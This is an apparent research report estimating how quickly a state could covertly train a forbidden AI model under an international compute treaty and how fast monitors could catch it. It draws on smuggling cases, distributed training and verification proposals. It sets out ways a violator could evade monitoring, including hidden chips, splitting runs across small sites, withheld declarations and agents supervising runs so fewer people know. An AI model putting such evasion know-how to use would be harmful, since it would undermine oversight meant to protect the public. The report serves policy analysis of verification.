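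Extra chips shorten a training run more than they shorten a series of experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) explain in *TasteVal*, a benchmark of how well AI systems design experiments, that more time gives researchers more rounds of learning from their results, while a bigger cluster only lets them try more things in each round. A state with ten times the chips therefore can't learn in one month what would otherwise take ten months.

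The model is also unfinished when the main run ends. Microsoft AI followed its main run with mid-training, which emphasized science, mathematics and coding, and then with *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens the methods that work. The main run was short compared with a whole project. *MAI-1*, a reference page on Microsoft's models, reports that the company used 8,192 Nvidia GB200 chips and 30 trillion tokens, and that 35 billion of the model's trillion parameters are active at a time. At six operations per active parameter per token, the run required 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. If a GB200 is as fast as two and a half H100s, the formula gives about nine days at 40% utilization.

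The formula tends to underestimate how long reinforcement learning takes. Most of the work is generating attempts, and memory rather than arithmetic limits the speed of that step, so chips achieve a smaller share of their peak speed. In INTELLECT-2, a reinforcement learning run by the company Prime Intellect, generating attempts used four times as much computing as training did, according to Epoch AI. A treaty that counted only operations in the training step would miss most of this work.

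### What makes the time shorter

Better algorithms reduce the numerator of the formula, the FLOP needed to reach a given level of capability. MIRI's draft cites research finding that this number has fallen by a factor of three each year. After three years of such progress, a violator needs only one twenty-seventh as much. A training run that took five years on 16 H100s then takes 67 days, and one that took 40 years on 1,000 H100s takes 18 months. To keep the same control over capability, monitors would have to watch for clusters a third as large each year, and eventually for consumer computers.

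At that rate, a violator facing a five-year run would finish sooner by first spending two years improving its methods. The run would then need one ninth of the FLOP and would end about two and a half years from now. The long times in the first table therefore hold only if progress in algorithms slows sharply, which is why MIRI would restrict research as well as computing. A ban might slow the average rate of progress, but a single discovery could still remove years of margin. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, reduced the FLOP needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

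A cap measured in H100-equivalents already accounts for faster chips, because fewer of them reach the limit. One GB200 NVL72 server, which holds 72 of Nvidia's newer chips, is well over the 16-chip cap. But newer chips usually need less space and electricity for the same computing power, so a violator can use a smaller site. Sources also define an H100-equivalent differently. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* compares chips by their 8-bit speed, while MIRI uses 16-bit speed. An H100 counts as one either way, but a chip designed mainly for 8-bit work counts for more in Epoch's totals.

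A violator may save the most time by starting from an existing model. According to MIRI, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP by mid-2025 and had published the weights of many of them, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which used four and five times the capped amount of compute, respectively. A violator can download one of these models, skip the main training run and do only post-training. At MIRI's assumed speed, 1,000 H100s would exceed the limit on post-training in little more than a day. MIRI concedes that nobody can stop people from using published models, and aims only to prevent large modifications of them.

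Weights stolen from a frontier laboratory would give a violator an even better start. A team that knows which design worked can also skip the experiments that led to it. Published or stolen methods would help most with the part of the project that extra chips can't speed up.

AI systems can now do some of this research themselves. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) found that in October the company's agents completed, unaided, an estimated 46% of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. The monitoring result may matter more for a covert project, because agents that can supervise a run reduce the number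 of people who have to know about it.

*TasteVal* measures something closer to breakout time. Each AI system had up to 40 hours on one H100 to get the best result it could on a research problem, such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model. The system chose the experiments, a coding agent that was the same for every participant ran them, and the system interpreted the results. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to do the same work without AI help in designing experiments. At least two experts attempted each of the eight tasks, and the best human attempt on each was the standard. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it typically reached a matching score in less than half the computing time.

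Suppose a covert project needs nine months for human-designed experiments and one month for its main training run. An AI system 2.3 times as efficient as humans at designing experiments would cut the total from ten months to about five. At the ends of the confidence interval, the total would be three months or nearly nine. The main run would still take a month unless the experiments led to a training method that needs less compute.

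This calculation is optimistic for the violator, because the tasks had quick feedback and easily verified results, and it is unclear how well skill on one chip carries over to designing a run on 100,000. The rate of improvement is more worrying. The leading systems' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. The quality of their final results, ignoring how much computing they used, has continued to double only about every 15 months.

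Jaffe and Sherburn also put their trend into an existing forecasting model, in what they call a naive substitution. The probability that AI could set off self-sustaining improvement just by choosing better experiments rose from 51% to 88%. If that happened, breakout times would keep falling even under a treaty that froze the world's stock of chips. The jump depends on extending a trend of about a year, so it is better evidence of how sensitive such forecasts are than of how likely the outcome is.

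### Training spread over many places

The formula doesn't include the location of the chips. Until recently this hardly mattered, because chips in a training run had to exchange results after every step, which required very fast links. Over the last few years, researchers have found ways for separate groups of chips to work for many steps and combine their results only occasionally. Early work on DiLoCo, one such method, found that groups could go up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss in performance.

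Companies now split training runs among their own sites on a large scale. Google DeepMind's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a method that lets each group of chips continue when another fails or falls behind. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a 12-billion-parameter model trained across four regions of the United States in a test matched the quality of training in one data center. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a much larger run that would draw 10 gigawatts across about a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometers. Epoch expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites before they resort to such a run.

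Splitting a very large run can even save time, because one failure can stall all the chips that work in lockstep. Google DeepMind simulated clusters in which each chip failed about once a year. A cluster of 2.4 million chips in a single group did useful work only 40% of the time, even when it could carry on without the failed parts, compared with 86% when the chips were split into 16 groups. At 150,000 chips, nearer the scale of a large covert project, splitting raised the share of useful time only from 88% to 99%.

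Training over the ordinary internet is much further behind. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest such runs had used about a thousandth of the computing used to train frontier models. The fastest active network performed 9 × 10<sup>17</sup> useful operations a second, about as many as 2,000 H100s in one building and 300 times fewer than a frontier data center. *Covenant-72B* (2026) then reported a larger model, with 72 billion parameters, trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens by participants who could join without permission. The run used about 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, half the threshold for MIRI's ban and well above the threshold for its monitoring. On the tests reported, the model was broadly competitive with models of similar size trained on conventional clusters.

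Splitting a run into separate groups makes each operation contribute less to the model's training. Epoch cites results showing that going from one group to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the computing, so the run takes 1.5 times as long to reach the same quality. If each further eightfold increase has the same effect, 10,000 groups would need six times the FLOP that one group needs. A run that takes 29 days in one place would take about six weeks in eight places and nearly six months in 10,000. The last figure is an extrapolation far beyond anything researchers have tested.

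Epoch concluded that training over the internet could technically reach frontier scale but probably wouldn't this decade, although it had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. Epoch identified gathering enough chips as the obstacle, based on comparisons with volunteer projects and cryptocurrency networks. Folding@home, a volunteer project for simulating proteins, could at its peak have done a run of 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 100 days. The forecast is less reassuring about a covert state project than about volunteers, because a government can buy its chips and, under a strict treaty, could gain an advantage at a scale far below today's frontier.

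MIRI changed its proposal in response to this work. Its original definition of a covered cluster already included any chips networked to work together, but this was hard to enforce against small sites that each fell below the limit. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) adds a memory limit equal to the total memory of 16 H100s. MIRI estimates that this nearly doubles the cost of a secret frontier-scale run on unregistered hardware, based on a simulator that extrapolates from smaller published experiments. Finding such a network would still depend on inspections, informants and chip records.

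### Which inputs are measured and which are guessed

| Input | Basis | Possible effect on the time |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed of a chip | Manufacturer's specification | Factor of 2, depending on number format |
| Share of peak achieved | Estimates of 30% to 50% | Factor of 1.7 |
| Loss from splitting a run | Experiments with few groups; extrapolation beyond | Factor of 1.5 to 6 |
| Progress in algorithms | Estimated from past models | Factor of 3 for each year |
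| Length of experiments | Guess | Months, perhaps more than a year |
| Number of hidden chips | Estimates from incomplete records | Factor of 100 or more |
| FLOP for a dangerous model | Guess | Unknown |

The best-understood inputs have the smallest effect on the calculated training time. Number format and achieved speed together can change it by a factor of about three, and engineers could narrow that range by testing. The largest data centers are also fairly well documented, though estimates go out of date quickly. At the end of 2025, Epoch put New Carlisle at about 300,000 H100-equivalents, less than half of Epoch's more recent figure. Lee (2025) projected in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that by the end of 2027 a single Microsoft site would be able to do more than 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month.

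The number of hidden chips is a much larger source of error. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP takes eight years on 1,000 chips, which would give almost any monitoring system time to find it, but only a month on 100,000.

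## Observed chip smuggling and how late it was noticed

There is no AI treaty to violate, so the closest record of hidden chips comes from violations of US export controls. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Smugglers have evaded the controls on a large scale, and the known cases give some idea of how many chips can disappear and how long it takes for the smuggling to become known.

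### How many chips went missing

The most thorough estimate is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which covers chips physically moved into China through the end of 2025. It leaves out chips that Chinese companies rented abroad, which was generally legal at the time. Every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and then reach a buyer in China, so Epoch made a separate estimate for each step.

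Epoch collected allegations of chip smuggling from indictments and news investigations, excluding attempts known to have failed. They add up to about 157,000 chips, or nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up almost nine-tenths of the H100-equivalent total. One involves servers built by the American company Supermicro (about 141,000 H100-equivalents), and the other involves chips imported by the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed that seem to be missing from its data centers (about 111,000). The other ten cases range from six chips to about 10,000.

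Epoch then lowered this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It counted between half and all of the Supermicro servers and between none and all of the missing Megaspeed chips, and took roughly another 20% off everything. It also raised the total to account for unnoticed smuggling, assuming that journalists and authorities had detected about 25% of the diverted computing power, partly because about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud come to light. The main text gives a plausible range of 10% to 80% for the detected share, but a footnote gives the upper end as 60%.

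The estimate depends heavily on the assumed detection rate. In a rough version of the calculation, the middle of each range gives about 190,000 H100-equivalents that reached China in known cases, or 150,000 after the 20% discount. The total is then 600,000 if known cases are 25% of it, 1.5 million if they are 10%, and 190,000 if they are 80%. Epoch's simulation, which repeatedly draws random values for all the uncertain inputs, gives a median of 530,000 and a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Uncertainty about the detection rate, which nobody has measured, could account for almost the whole width of that range.

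The estimate from the buyers' end does not use a detection rate. It multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Reporters found between 70 and 100 sellers in 2024. Epoch assumed 38 to 150 sellers for that year and 20 to 200 for 2025, each usually selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers. This gives a median of 700,000 and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Much of the method comes from the think tank CNAS (2025), which found 132 online listings for controlled chips, implying a stock of around 100,000 H100s.

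Epoch averaged the two estimates to get its main result, a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of all the AI computing power in China. Averaging made the range narrower than that of either estimate. This narrowing would be fully justified only if the estimates' errors were independent, but both rely heavily on the same kind of news reports.

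Customs data offer a way to check for smuggling without informants. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarizes a September 2026 comparison in which China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Some of these servers may already be counted in Epoch's total, so the figure supports that total but can't be added to it.

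The smuggled chips went to many different buyers, and there is no sign that anyone has gathered them for a single training run. Together, the chips could in theory finish such a run within days or weeks.

### Three cases and their dates

American rules bar TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei, the Chinese technology company, but other companies ordered them from TSMC on Huawei's behalf. TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart, opened a Huawei Ascend 910B processor and found a TSMC-made *die*, the piece of silicon that does the computing. PhoneArena's *U.S. will blacklist company whose TSMC chip was discovered* reported that TechInsights told TSMC in October 2024, and that TSMC then told the US Commerce Department, matched the die to a design ordered by a Chinese company called Sophgo, and stopped supplying Sophgo that month. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B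 shipments* reported that Sophgo said it had no direct business links with Huawei.

The scale became public five months later, in March 2025, when the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) cited government officials as saying that TSMC had made more than 2 million of these dies and that Huawei now had all of them, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Acquired Over 2 Million AI Chip Dies Manufactured by TSMC* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* dates the acquisition to 2024. If the orders began that year, the detection lag was ten months at most.

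This case is a problem for proposals to monitor chips from the factory onward, because TSMC, the narrowest point in the supply chain, apparently didn't know whom it was supplying. Cutting off Sophgo also did nothing about the dies already delivered. A year later, TechInsights was still finding TSMC dies in Huawei's newer processors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025).

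The Supermicro case is better dated. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, claiming to be the end user, and passed many of them on to China. At least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. When Supermicro audited the buyer that August, the conspirators allegedly showed it thousands of non-working replicas and later prepared some of them for a Commerce Department inspection. Prosecutors made the indictment public in March 2026.

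One of the three accused, a broker, pleaded guilty to four counts in October, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Another, a Supermicro co-founder, denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026).

The Megaspeed case remains unresolved. Bloomberg reported in late 2025 that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, but that Nvidia had counted only about 86,000 at its sites. The other 50,000 could be in storage or in China. Most seem to be from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which didn't reach customers in large numbers until about the start of 2025, so they can't have been missing for long.

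| Case | When the chips moved | First documented check or suspicion | Public disclosure | Lag to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's dies | 2024, perhaps earlier | October 2024 | October 2024; full scale in March 2025 | Up to 10 months; up to 15 for the scale |
| Supermicro, whole scheme | 2024 and 2025 | Company audit, August 2025 | March 2026 | 15 to 26 months from the first purchase |
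| Supermicro, spring shipments | April and May 2025 | Company audit, August 2025 | March 2026 | 10 to 11 months |
| Megaspeed | 2023 to 2025, if at all | Nvidia's count, by late 2025 | Late 2025 | Probably a year or less for most chips |

Authorities sometimes intercept shipments before they leave the country, as Malaysian customs officers did when they seized 72 servers at Kuala Lumpur airport in June 2026, according to OECD's *Malaysia Seizes $13M in Smuggled AI Chips at Kuala Lumpur Airport* (2026). But that shipment was worth about a fortieth of what the Supermicro scheme allegedly moved in three weeks.

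### What officials may have known earlier

The lags in the table end on the date the public found out, but governments often know sooner. Epoch notes a long gap between the Commerce Department's hold on shipments to Supermicro's customer and the indictment. Prosecutors may wait to gather evidence that will convince a court or to catch more of the people involved. The detection lag in the Supermicro case was therefore shorter than 15 to 26 months, perhaps much shorter.

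The total for Huawei's dies also came from officials, who must have known it before CSIS published it. Gregory Allen, an analyst at CSIS, told Congress that there was no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023, but he had heard a different account from industry sources. Outsiders can't tell how much more the government knows. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* expressed only the hope that the government secretly keeps a credible estimate.

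Even so, officials' general worries about the region didn't stop the trade. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that by March 2025, Washington had asked Malaysia to ensure that Nvidia servers stayed in the data centers they were meant for. The $510 million of Supermicro servers began moving through Southeast Asia to China about a month later. Officials needed evidence about a particular buyer before they could act.

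### What outsiders can see of a data center

Large data centers are harder to hide than chips. Epoch AI has tracked them publicly since November 2025, beginning with 13 in the United States. According to its *Methodology*, the first lead usually comes from an announcement, a news story or an existing database. Analysts then check satellite images for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse. They use the cooling equipment to estimate how much power the site can use, and from that the number of chips. Permits published by local governments often give the generators' capacity and the owner's name.

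Images can reveal construction before the owner announces it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports that the earliest signs of a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were fenced construction yards in May 2024, five months before the announcement. Images can also help check compliance. The same study reports that permits allowed xAI 15 temporary gas turbines at its Memphis site, but photographs taken from a hired plane in spring 2025 showed 35. xAI began removing the extra turbines after public complaints.

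In both cases the analysts knew where to look. According to the study, satellite images are poorly suited to finding data centers without prior leads. They also show little about how a finished building is being used.

Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows that a site can be visible long before it is noticed. The timeline in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* begins with land clearing in October 2023, after an official ceremony. The first building was running by June 2025, so anyone watching from the start would have had 20 months' warning. By August 2026 the site had the computing power of about 81,000 H100s. Epoch published its report in November 2026, 17 months after the first building was running.

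News of a planned data centre sometimes leaks before there is much to photograph. DeepSeek is planning a one-gigawatt site elsewhere in Inner Mongolia that could start partial operations in late 2027 or early 2028. Reporters had learned of it from people familiar with the project by summer 2026, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. A year or more of warning is realistic for sites like these because most take between just over one year and 3.6 years to build, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026).

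Epoch estimated on December 3, 2026 that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing power, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. This isn't a detection rate, because Epoch concentrates on the largest sites and is still adding others. Even so, most of the missing sites belong to companies with no particular reason to hide them. Epoch says it can miss sites below 100 megawatts, sites in places that don't publish permits, and buildings with no obvious outdoor cooling. A standard Amazon building of that last type can hold tens of thousands of chips.

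The 100-megawatt threshold is uncomfortably high, because a site just below it could complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in seven weeks. At New Carlisle's ratio of 1.6 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, such a site could hold about 60,000 H100-equivalents.

### How far the smuggling record applies to a treaty

Export controls have been weakly enforced, and better enforcement would shorten the detection lag. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 diverted shipments, worth only $13.4 million in total, mainly by reading trade records. A treaty could provide inspectors, declared inventories and perhaps some way of tracking chips. Intelligence services would probably also give a suspected treaty violation more attention than they give smuggling, and monitors wouldn't have to wait until they could prove a crime in court.

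State secrecy would lengthen the detection lag. Smugglers need customers, so they advertise, and they can do so openly because selling controlled chips is not illegal in China. Epoch's estimate from the buyers' end depends on this openness. A government hiding a project from treaty inspectors would have no need to advertise, and it could withhold permits, falsify customs figures and punish leaks. Investigators also get many chances to detect smuggling, because one arrest can expose years of earlier deals, but they might get only a few chances to detect a single state project.

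The size of a project also affects how quickly it is found. A large covert run needs many chips in one place, with a lot of power and cooling, whereas smuggled chips can end up in small numbers almost anywhere. A site of several hundred megawatts should therefore be quicker to find than the same chips in a black market. The difference is much smaller for a 50-megawatt site or a project spread over several small sites.

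The known cases are also a biased sample, because a scheme is recorded only once someone catches it. Suppose ten schemes begin on the same day, and five are discovered after one year and five after four. After two years, an investigator will find five cases, all with a lag of one year, although the true average is two and a half years. If Epoch is right that only about 25% of smuggled computing power had been discovered, the table mainly shows the schemes that were discovered fastest, and the typical lag is longer than the table suggests. The bias may be smaller for a covert training project, since large operations are probably easier to catch than small ones, but the Supermicro scheme was the largest known and still continued into a second year.

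Instead of smuggling chips after a treaty began, a violator could hold back chips it already had. Monitors would then have no purchase or border crossing to notice, so the lag would be even longer. Even an honest first declaration would be hard to verify. Epoch's range for smuggled chips is 1.3 million H100-equivalents wide, so China could leave 100,000 out of its declaration and the total would still look plausible.

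## Studies of how fast monitors could find a hidden run

The smuggling cases show how long detection takes when monitoring is weak. Since 2023, several research groups have studied what monitors could do under a treaty that gave them inspectors, chip records and sensors. Their reports describe dozens of methods but rarely estimate how long each would take to detect a run, so readers usually have to infer the lag from how the method works.

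In 2024, Wasil and colleagues sorted ten monitoring methods by the cooperation they need. A state can use five of them without another state's cooperation, including satellite images and customs data. Three require letting inspectors into data centers, chip factories and AI companies. The other two require new chips that report their location or activity. For studying breakout, sorting the methods by when they could first give warning is more useful.

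| Method | Earliest alarm | Cooperation needed | Available today? | Lag its authors give |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customs, sales and financial records | Before the run | None | Yes | None |
| Tracking chips from the factory | Before | Chipmakers and host countries | No | None |
| Satellite images | Before | None | Yes | None |
| Electricity records | Before or during | Utilities | Yes | None |
| Sampling the logs of declared chips | During or just after | Inspectors' access; chips that keep logs | No | 30 days after the run ends |
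| Network taps and power sensors | During | Access to data centers | No | None |
| Informants and interviews | Any stage | None for informants; access for interviews | Yes | None |
| Signs of the model in use | After | None | Partly | None |

### Before the run

A violator without chips has to get them first, so chip records can give the earliest warning. Under chip tracking, monitors would record every new AI chip at the factory and follow it through packaging and sale to a declared data center. Inspectors would periodically check that it was still there. If they counted all the chips every three months, they would notice a missing batch within three months, and the violator would still have to install the chips and complete a run. Koopmanschap and Barten consider such a system technically sufficient for new chips, since governments could halt production at the few plants involved if tracking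 failed.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) argued that monitors should track chips rather than look for data centers, partly because electricity use is a weak signal. The world has around 500 data centers above 10 megawatts, and chips' computing power per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year. At that rate, a cluster built three years later needs about a quarter as much electricity for the same computing power.

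For chips sold before tracking began, monitors have to find the buildings that house them, and construction is a good time to look. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) found that even for underwater data centers, an unusual type of site, satellites can see building and maintenance more easily than operation.

Larger data centers are much easier to find in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test of a program that identifies data centers in such images. The program recognized every site above 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, and missed all four smaller ones. A site of 10,000 H100s needs cooling equipment that is unusually large for its building, while smaller sites look more like ordinary commercial property. But four smaller sites are too few to establish the minimum size the program can detect.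 Labeling a picture of a known site is also easier than searching a whole country, which may be why Epoch AI can still miss data centers several times larger than 10 megawatts.

The program's test also involved owners with no particular reason to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to conceal, but they can't rule out hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000. Electricity records could help because data centers draw nearly constant power, but so do many factories and cryptocurrency mines. A government hiding a project could also stop its utilities from sharing their records.

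Koopmanschap and Barten divide the monitors' work into three tasks: preventing misuse of declared chips, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. As the computing needed for a dangerous model falls, they expect the search for hidden chips to become unworkable first. Small sites far outnumber large ones. The world has between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts, but between 10,000 and 30,000 above 100 kilowatts. Yet the eight proposals they compared focus on declared chips.

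Good tracking of new chips would make the search easier, since hidden sites could no longer grow. Monitors would mainly need to find what a state had kept back when the agreement began. Koopmanschap and Barten don't estimate how long that would take.

### Sampling inspections

A violator could also misuse chips that monitors already know about. Inspectors can't watch millions of chips individually, but they can check a random sample. For AI training, Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that software built into each chip occasionally save a record of the model weights in the chip's memory, and that developers keep a transcript of how they trained each model. Inspectors would collect the records from a sample of chips and check them against the transcripts, partly by rerunning short pieces of the training. A record that matched no declared run would be evidence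 of a violation.

If the violator misuses a share *q* of the chips and inspectors check *n* of them at random, then:

**chance of finding at least one misused chip = 1 − (1 − q)<sup>n</sup>**

If a violator misuses a fraction *q* of the chips, the chance that *n* random checks all miss those chips is (1 − *q*)<sup>n</sup>. When *q* is 1%, 300 checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one misused chip. The total number of chips hardly matters if *q* stays the same, so 300 checks work about as well for ten million chips as for 100,000.

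A smaller violation takes more checks to find, but it also lasts longer. The table assumes a country with a million declared chips, each as fast as an H100 at 40% of its peak speed.

| Chips misused | Share | Checks for a 95% chance | Time to complete 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10% | 29 | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 1% | 299 | 9.5 months |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 2,995 | 8 years |

Inspectors who checked 30 chips a month, spread evenly, would have a 94% to 95% chance of catching any of these runs before it ended. Using fewer chips for longer would therefore barely help a violator evade this method.

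The interval between inspections determines the lag. If inspectors come once a month, a run that starts just after they leave could go unnoticed for nearly a month, long enough for a 29-day run to finish. Shavit's basic target was a 90% chance of catching a run within 30 days of its end, which is soon enough to punish a violator but too late to stop the training.

Shavit also described rolling samples, which could catch a run earlier. Suppose a violator is misusing 1% of the chips, and inspectors check 75 chips a week instead of 300 once a month. The chance that they have found a misused chip is 53% after one week, 78% after two, 90% after three and 95% after four. They would still need time to rerun the training and rule out errors. In one estimate, Shavit put the staff required at 232 inspectors, a modest number for an international agency.

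The formula applies only to chips on the inspectors' list. A hidden chip can't be sampled, so even checking every declared chip would reveal nothing about it. Shavit therefore combined sampling with monitoring of the chip supply, to keep anyone from building up a large unlisted stock. This still doesn't cover chips sold before the monitoring began or older chips that can't keep secure logs. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, calculated that replacing insecure chips with four million new H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

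### Sensors and people during the run

Mauricio Baker, who also wrote on nuclear verification, and his colleagues looked for checks that don't all depend on one technology. They described six largely independent "layers": security features inside the chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The study covers projects that use thousands of chips for several months.

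The sensors would measure how much power the chips draw, and inspectors would use the readings to estimate how much computing took place. If the declared work accounted for only part of it, the chips must also have been running undeclared work. In principle, inspectors with continuous readings could find a large discrepancy within days, though Baker and colleagues don't estimate the detection lag.

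Monitors can miss a run that uses less computing than the margin of error in their readings. Suppose inspectors can account for a data center's computing to within 5%. At a site with 100,000 H100s, that margin could hide the work of 5,000 chips, which would take 19 months to complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Monitors could probably tolerate this if the treaty capped runs at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Under MIRI's much lower cap of 10<sup>24</sup>, the same 5,000 chips could complete a forbidden run in six days.

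None of this equipment is ready for use against a determined state. Baker and colleagues expect that violators could get around both the chip features and the external devices until researchers solve a long list of problems. Accurate accounting might also need a sensor for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them. In 2024, one of the main approaches to such devices received $4.1 million in research grants.

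The layers that rely on people could start much sooner, since whistleblower programs and interviews need no new technology. Published contributor lists suggest how many people might know about a frontier project. Baker and colleagues counted 287 names for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini, and these lists probably omit many others, such as data center builders.

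The sampling formula gives a rough estimate of how likely an informant is to expose a project of a given size. Suppose each person independently has a 1% chance per year of telling monitors about the project. With 287 people, the chance that at least one tells them is 94% over a year but only 21% over a month. With 30 people, it is 26% over a year. Informants are therefore much more likely to expose a year of preparation than a month of training.

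The 1% figure is invented, and the real chance could be far lower because a government would choose loyal people and watch them. Baker and colleagues also expect AI to reduce the number of people a project needs, but they suggest that some would remain, including managers and the staff who build and maintain the sites.

### After the run

Monitors who miss the training may still notice the model if a state makes scientific, economic or military advances that its declared models can't explain. But Baker and colleagues warn that such effects might not be visible before the model causes harm, especially if its owner uses it only internally, for example to speed up AI research. Outsiders would also have trouble distinguishing the work of a forbidden model from that of a permitted one. The lag before detection has no upper limit, because the violator decides when to use the model openly.

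Daley (2026) wrote in *Proving the Negative* that a system provides "information, not a warning" if it detects a run only after the owner has trained and copied the model. Such information could still justify sanctions, and the prospect of sanctions might deter a violator.

### Speed against visibility

A violator can shorten a run by using more chips, but a larger project is easier to detect. Using ten times as many chips cuts the time to about a tenth but takes more money and probably more people.

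If the monthly chance of discovery rose in exact proportion to the number of chips, as in the sampling example, choosing between a small, slow project and a large, fast one would make almost no difference to the total risk. Other detection methods don't scale this way. Satellites are much better at finding large sites, which favors a small, slow project. Informants and intelligence agencies get more opportunities as time passes, which favors a short one. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, describes both pressures and concludes that some violators, including those training the most capable models, would probably choose long runs.

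How long a run can usefully last depends on how fast AI is advancing, because a run that takes too long will be overtaken by one that starts later with better chips and methods. In the model Rahman uses, the longest worthwhile run is one divided by the sum of the continuous yearly growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending. These rates are now about 0.31, 1.10 and 1.25, which gives about four and a half months. Rahman assumes that a strict treaty would reduce them to about 0.06, 0.41 and 0.03, which gives two years. A treaty that slowed AI research would make much slower runs worthwhile but also give monitors longer to find them.

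Splitting the work among many small sites would remove the large building that satellites can see, but MIRI argues that monitors could still discover the project in three ways. When the agreement began, its members would locate and register most existing chips, leaving few for a secret network. Whistleblowers could report the project, since MIRI expects a frontier-scale run to need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one. Inspectors could visit suspected sites and might find evidence that led them to the rest. MIRI's added memory limit would make all three methods more effective by requiring five times as many sites.

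MIRI concludes that such a project would be "highly unlikely" to stay secret. Rahman is somewhat more cautious in the full paper, calling existing technical countermeasures insufficient and relying on a combination of chip tracking, whistleblower programs, limits on unregistered hardware and conventional intelligence work. Rahman expects internet monitoring to be of little use.

Neither source gives a probability of detection or a lag. The argument about technicians is plausible, but chip smuggling is a reason for some caution. Dozens of sellers and their suppliers moved chips into China for years before the scale of the trade became clear. However, those sellers had little reason to inform on one another, while a treaty could offer rewards and protection to informants.

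### From suspicion to proof

Monitors also have to avoid false accusations. If 1% of honestly used chips gave a suspicious record because of some fault, a monthly check of 300 chips would produce about three false alarms. Inspectors would then have a 95% chance of finding at least one suspicious record each month, even in a country where nobody was cheating. With an error rate of 0.01%, they would get about one false alarm every three years.

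False alarms are a bigger problem in the search for hidden sites, because very few of the candidates are violations. Suppose 10,000 buildings include ten hidden data centers, and a method flags 95% of them and 1% of other buildings. It will flag nine or ten hidden data centers and about 100 other buildings, so a flagged building has only a 9% chance of being a violation. If a second, independent method with the same error rates also flags it, the chance rises to 90%, but using the second method may add weeks to the search.

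The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative report *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) discusses the difficulty of verifying that no hidden project exists. No number of clean inspections can rule out a secret site, so monitors will always have some doubt, and governments have to decide how much doubt justifies action.

For ambiguous evidence, Baker and colleagues suggest a series of increasingly burdensome steps. Monitors could ask for an explanation, investigate a particular site, demand more intrusive checks, require a temporary pause in computing, or impose partial penalties. They don't say how long each step should take. The Iran deal allowed up to 24 days to settle a dispute over access to one site, which is most of the length of a 29-day run.

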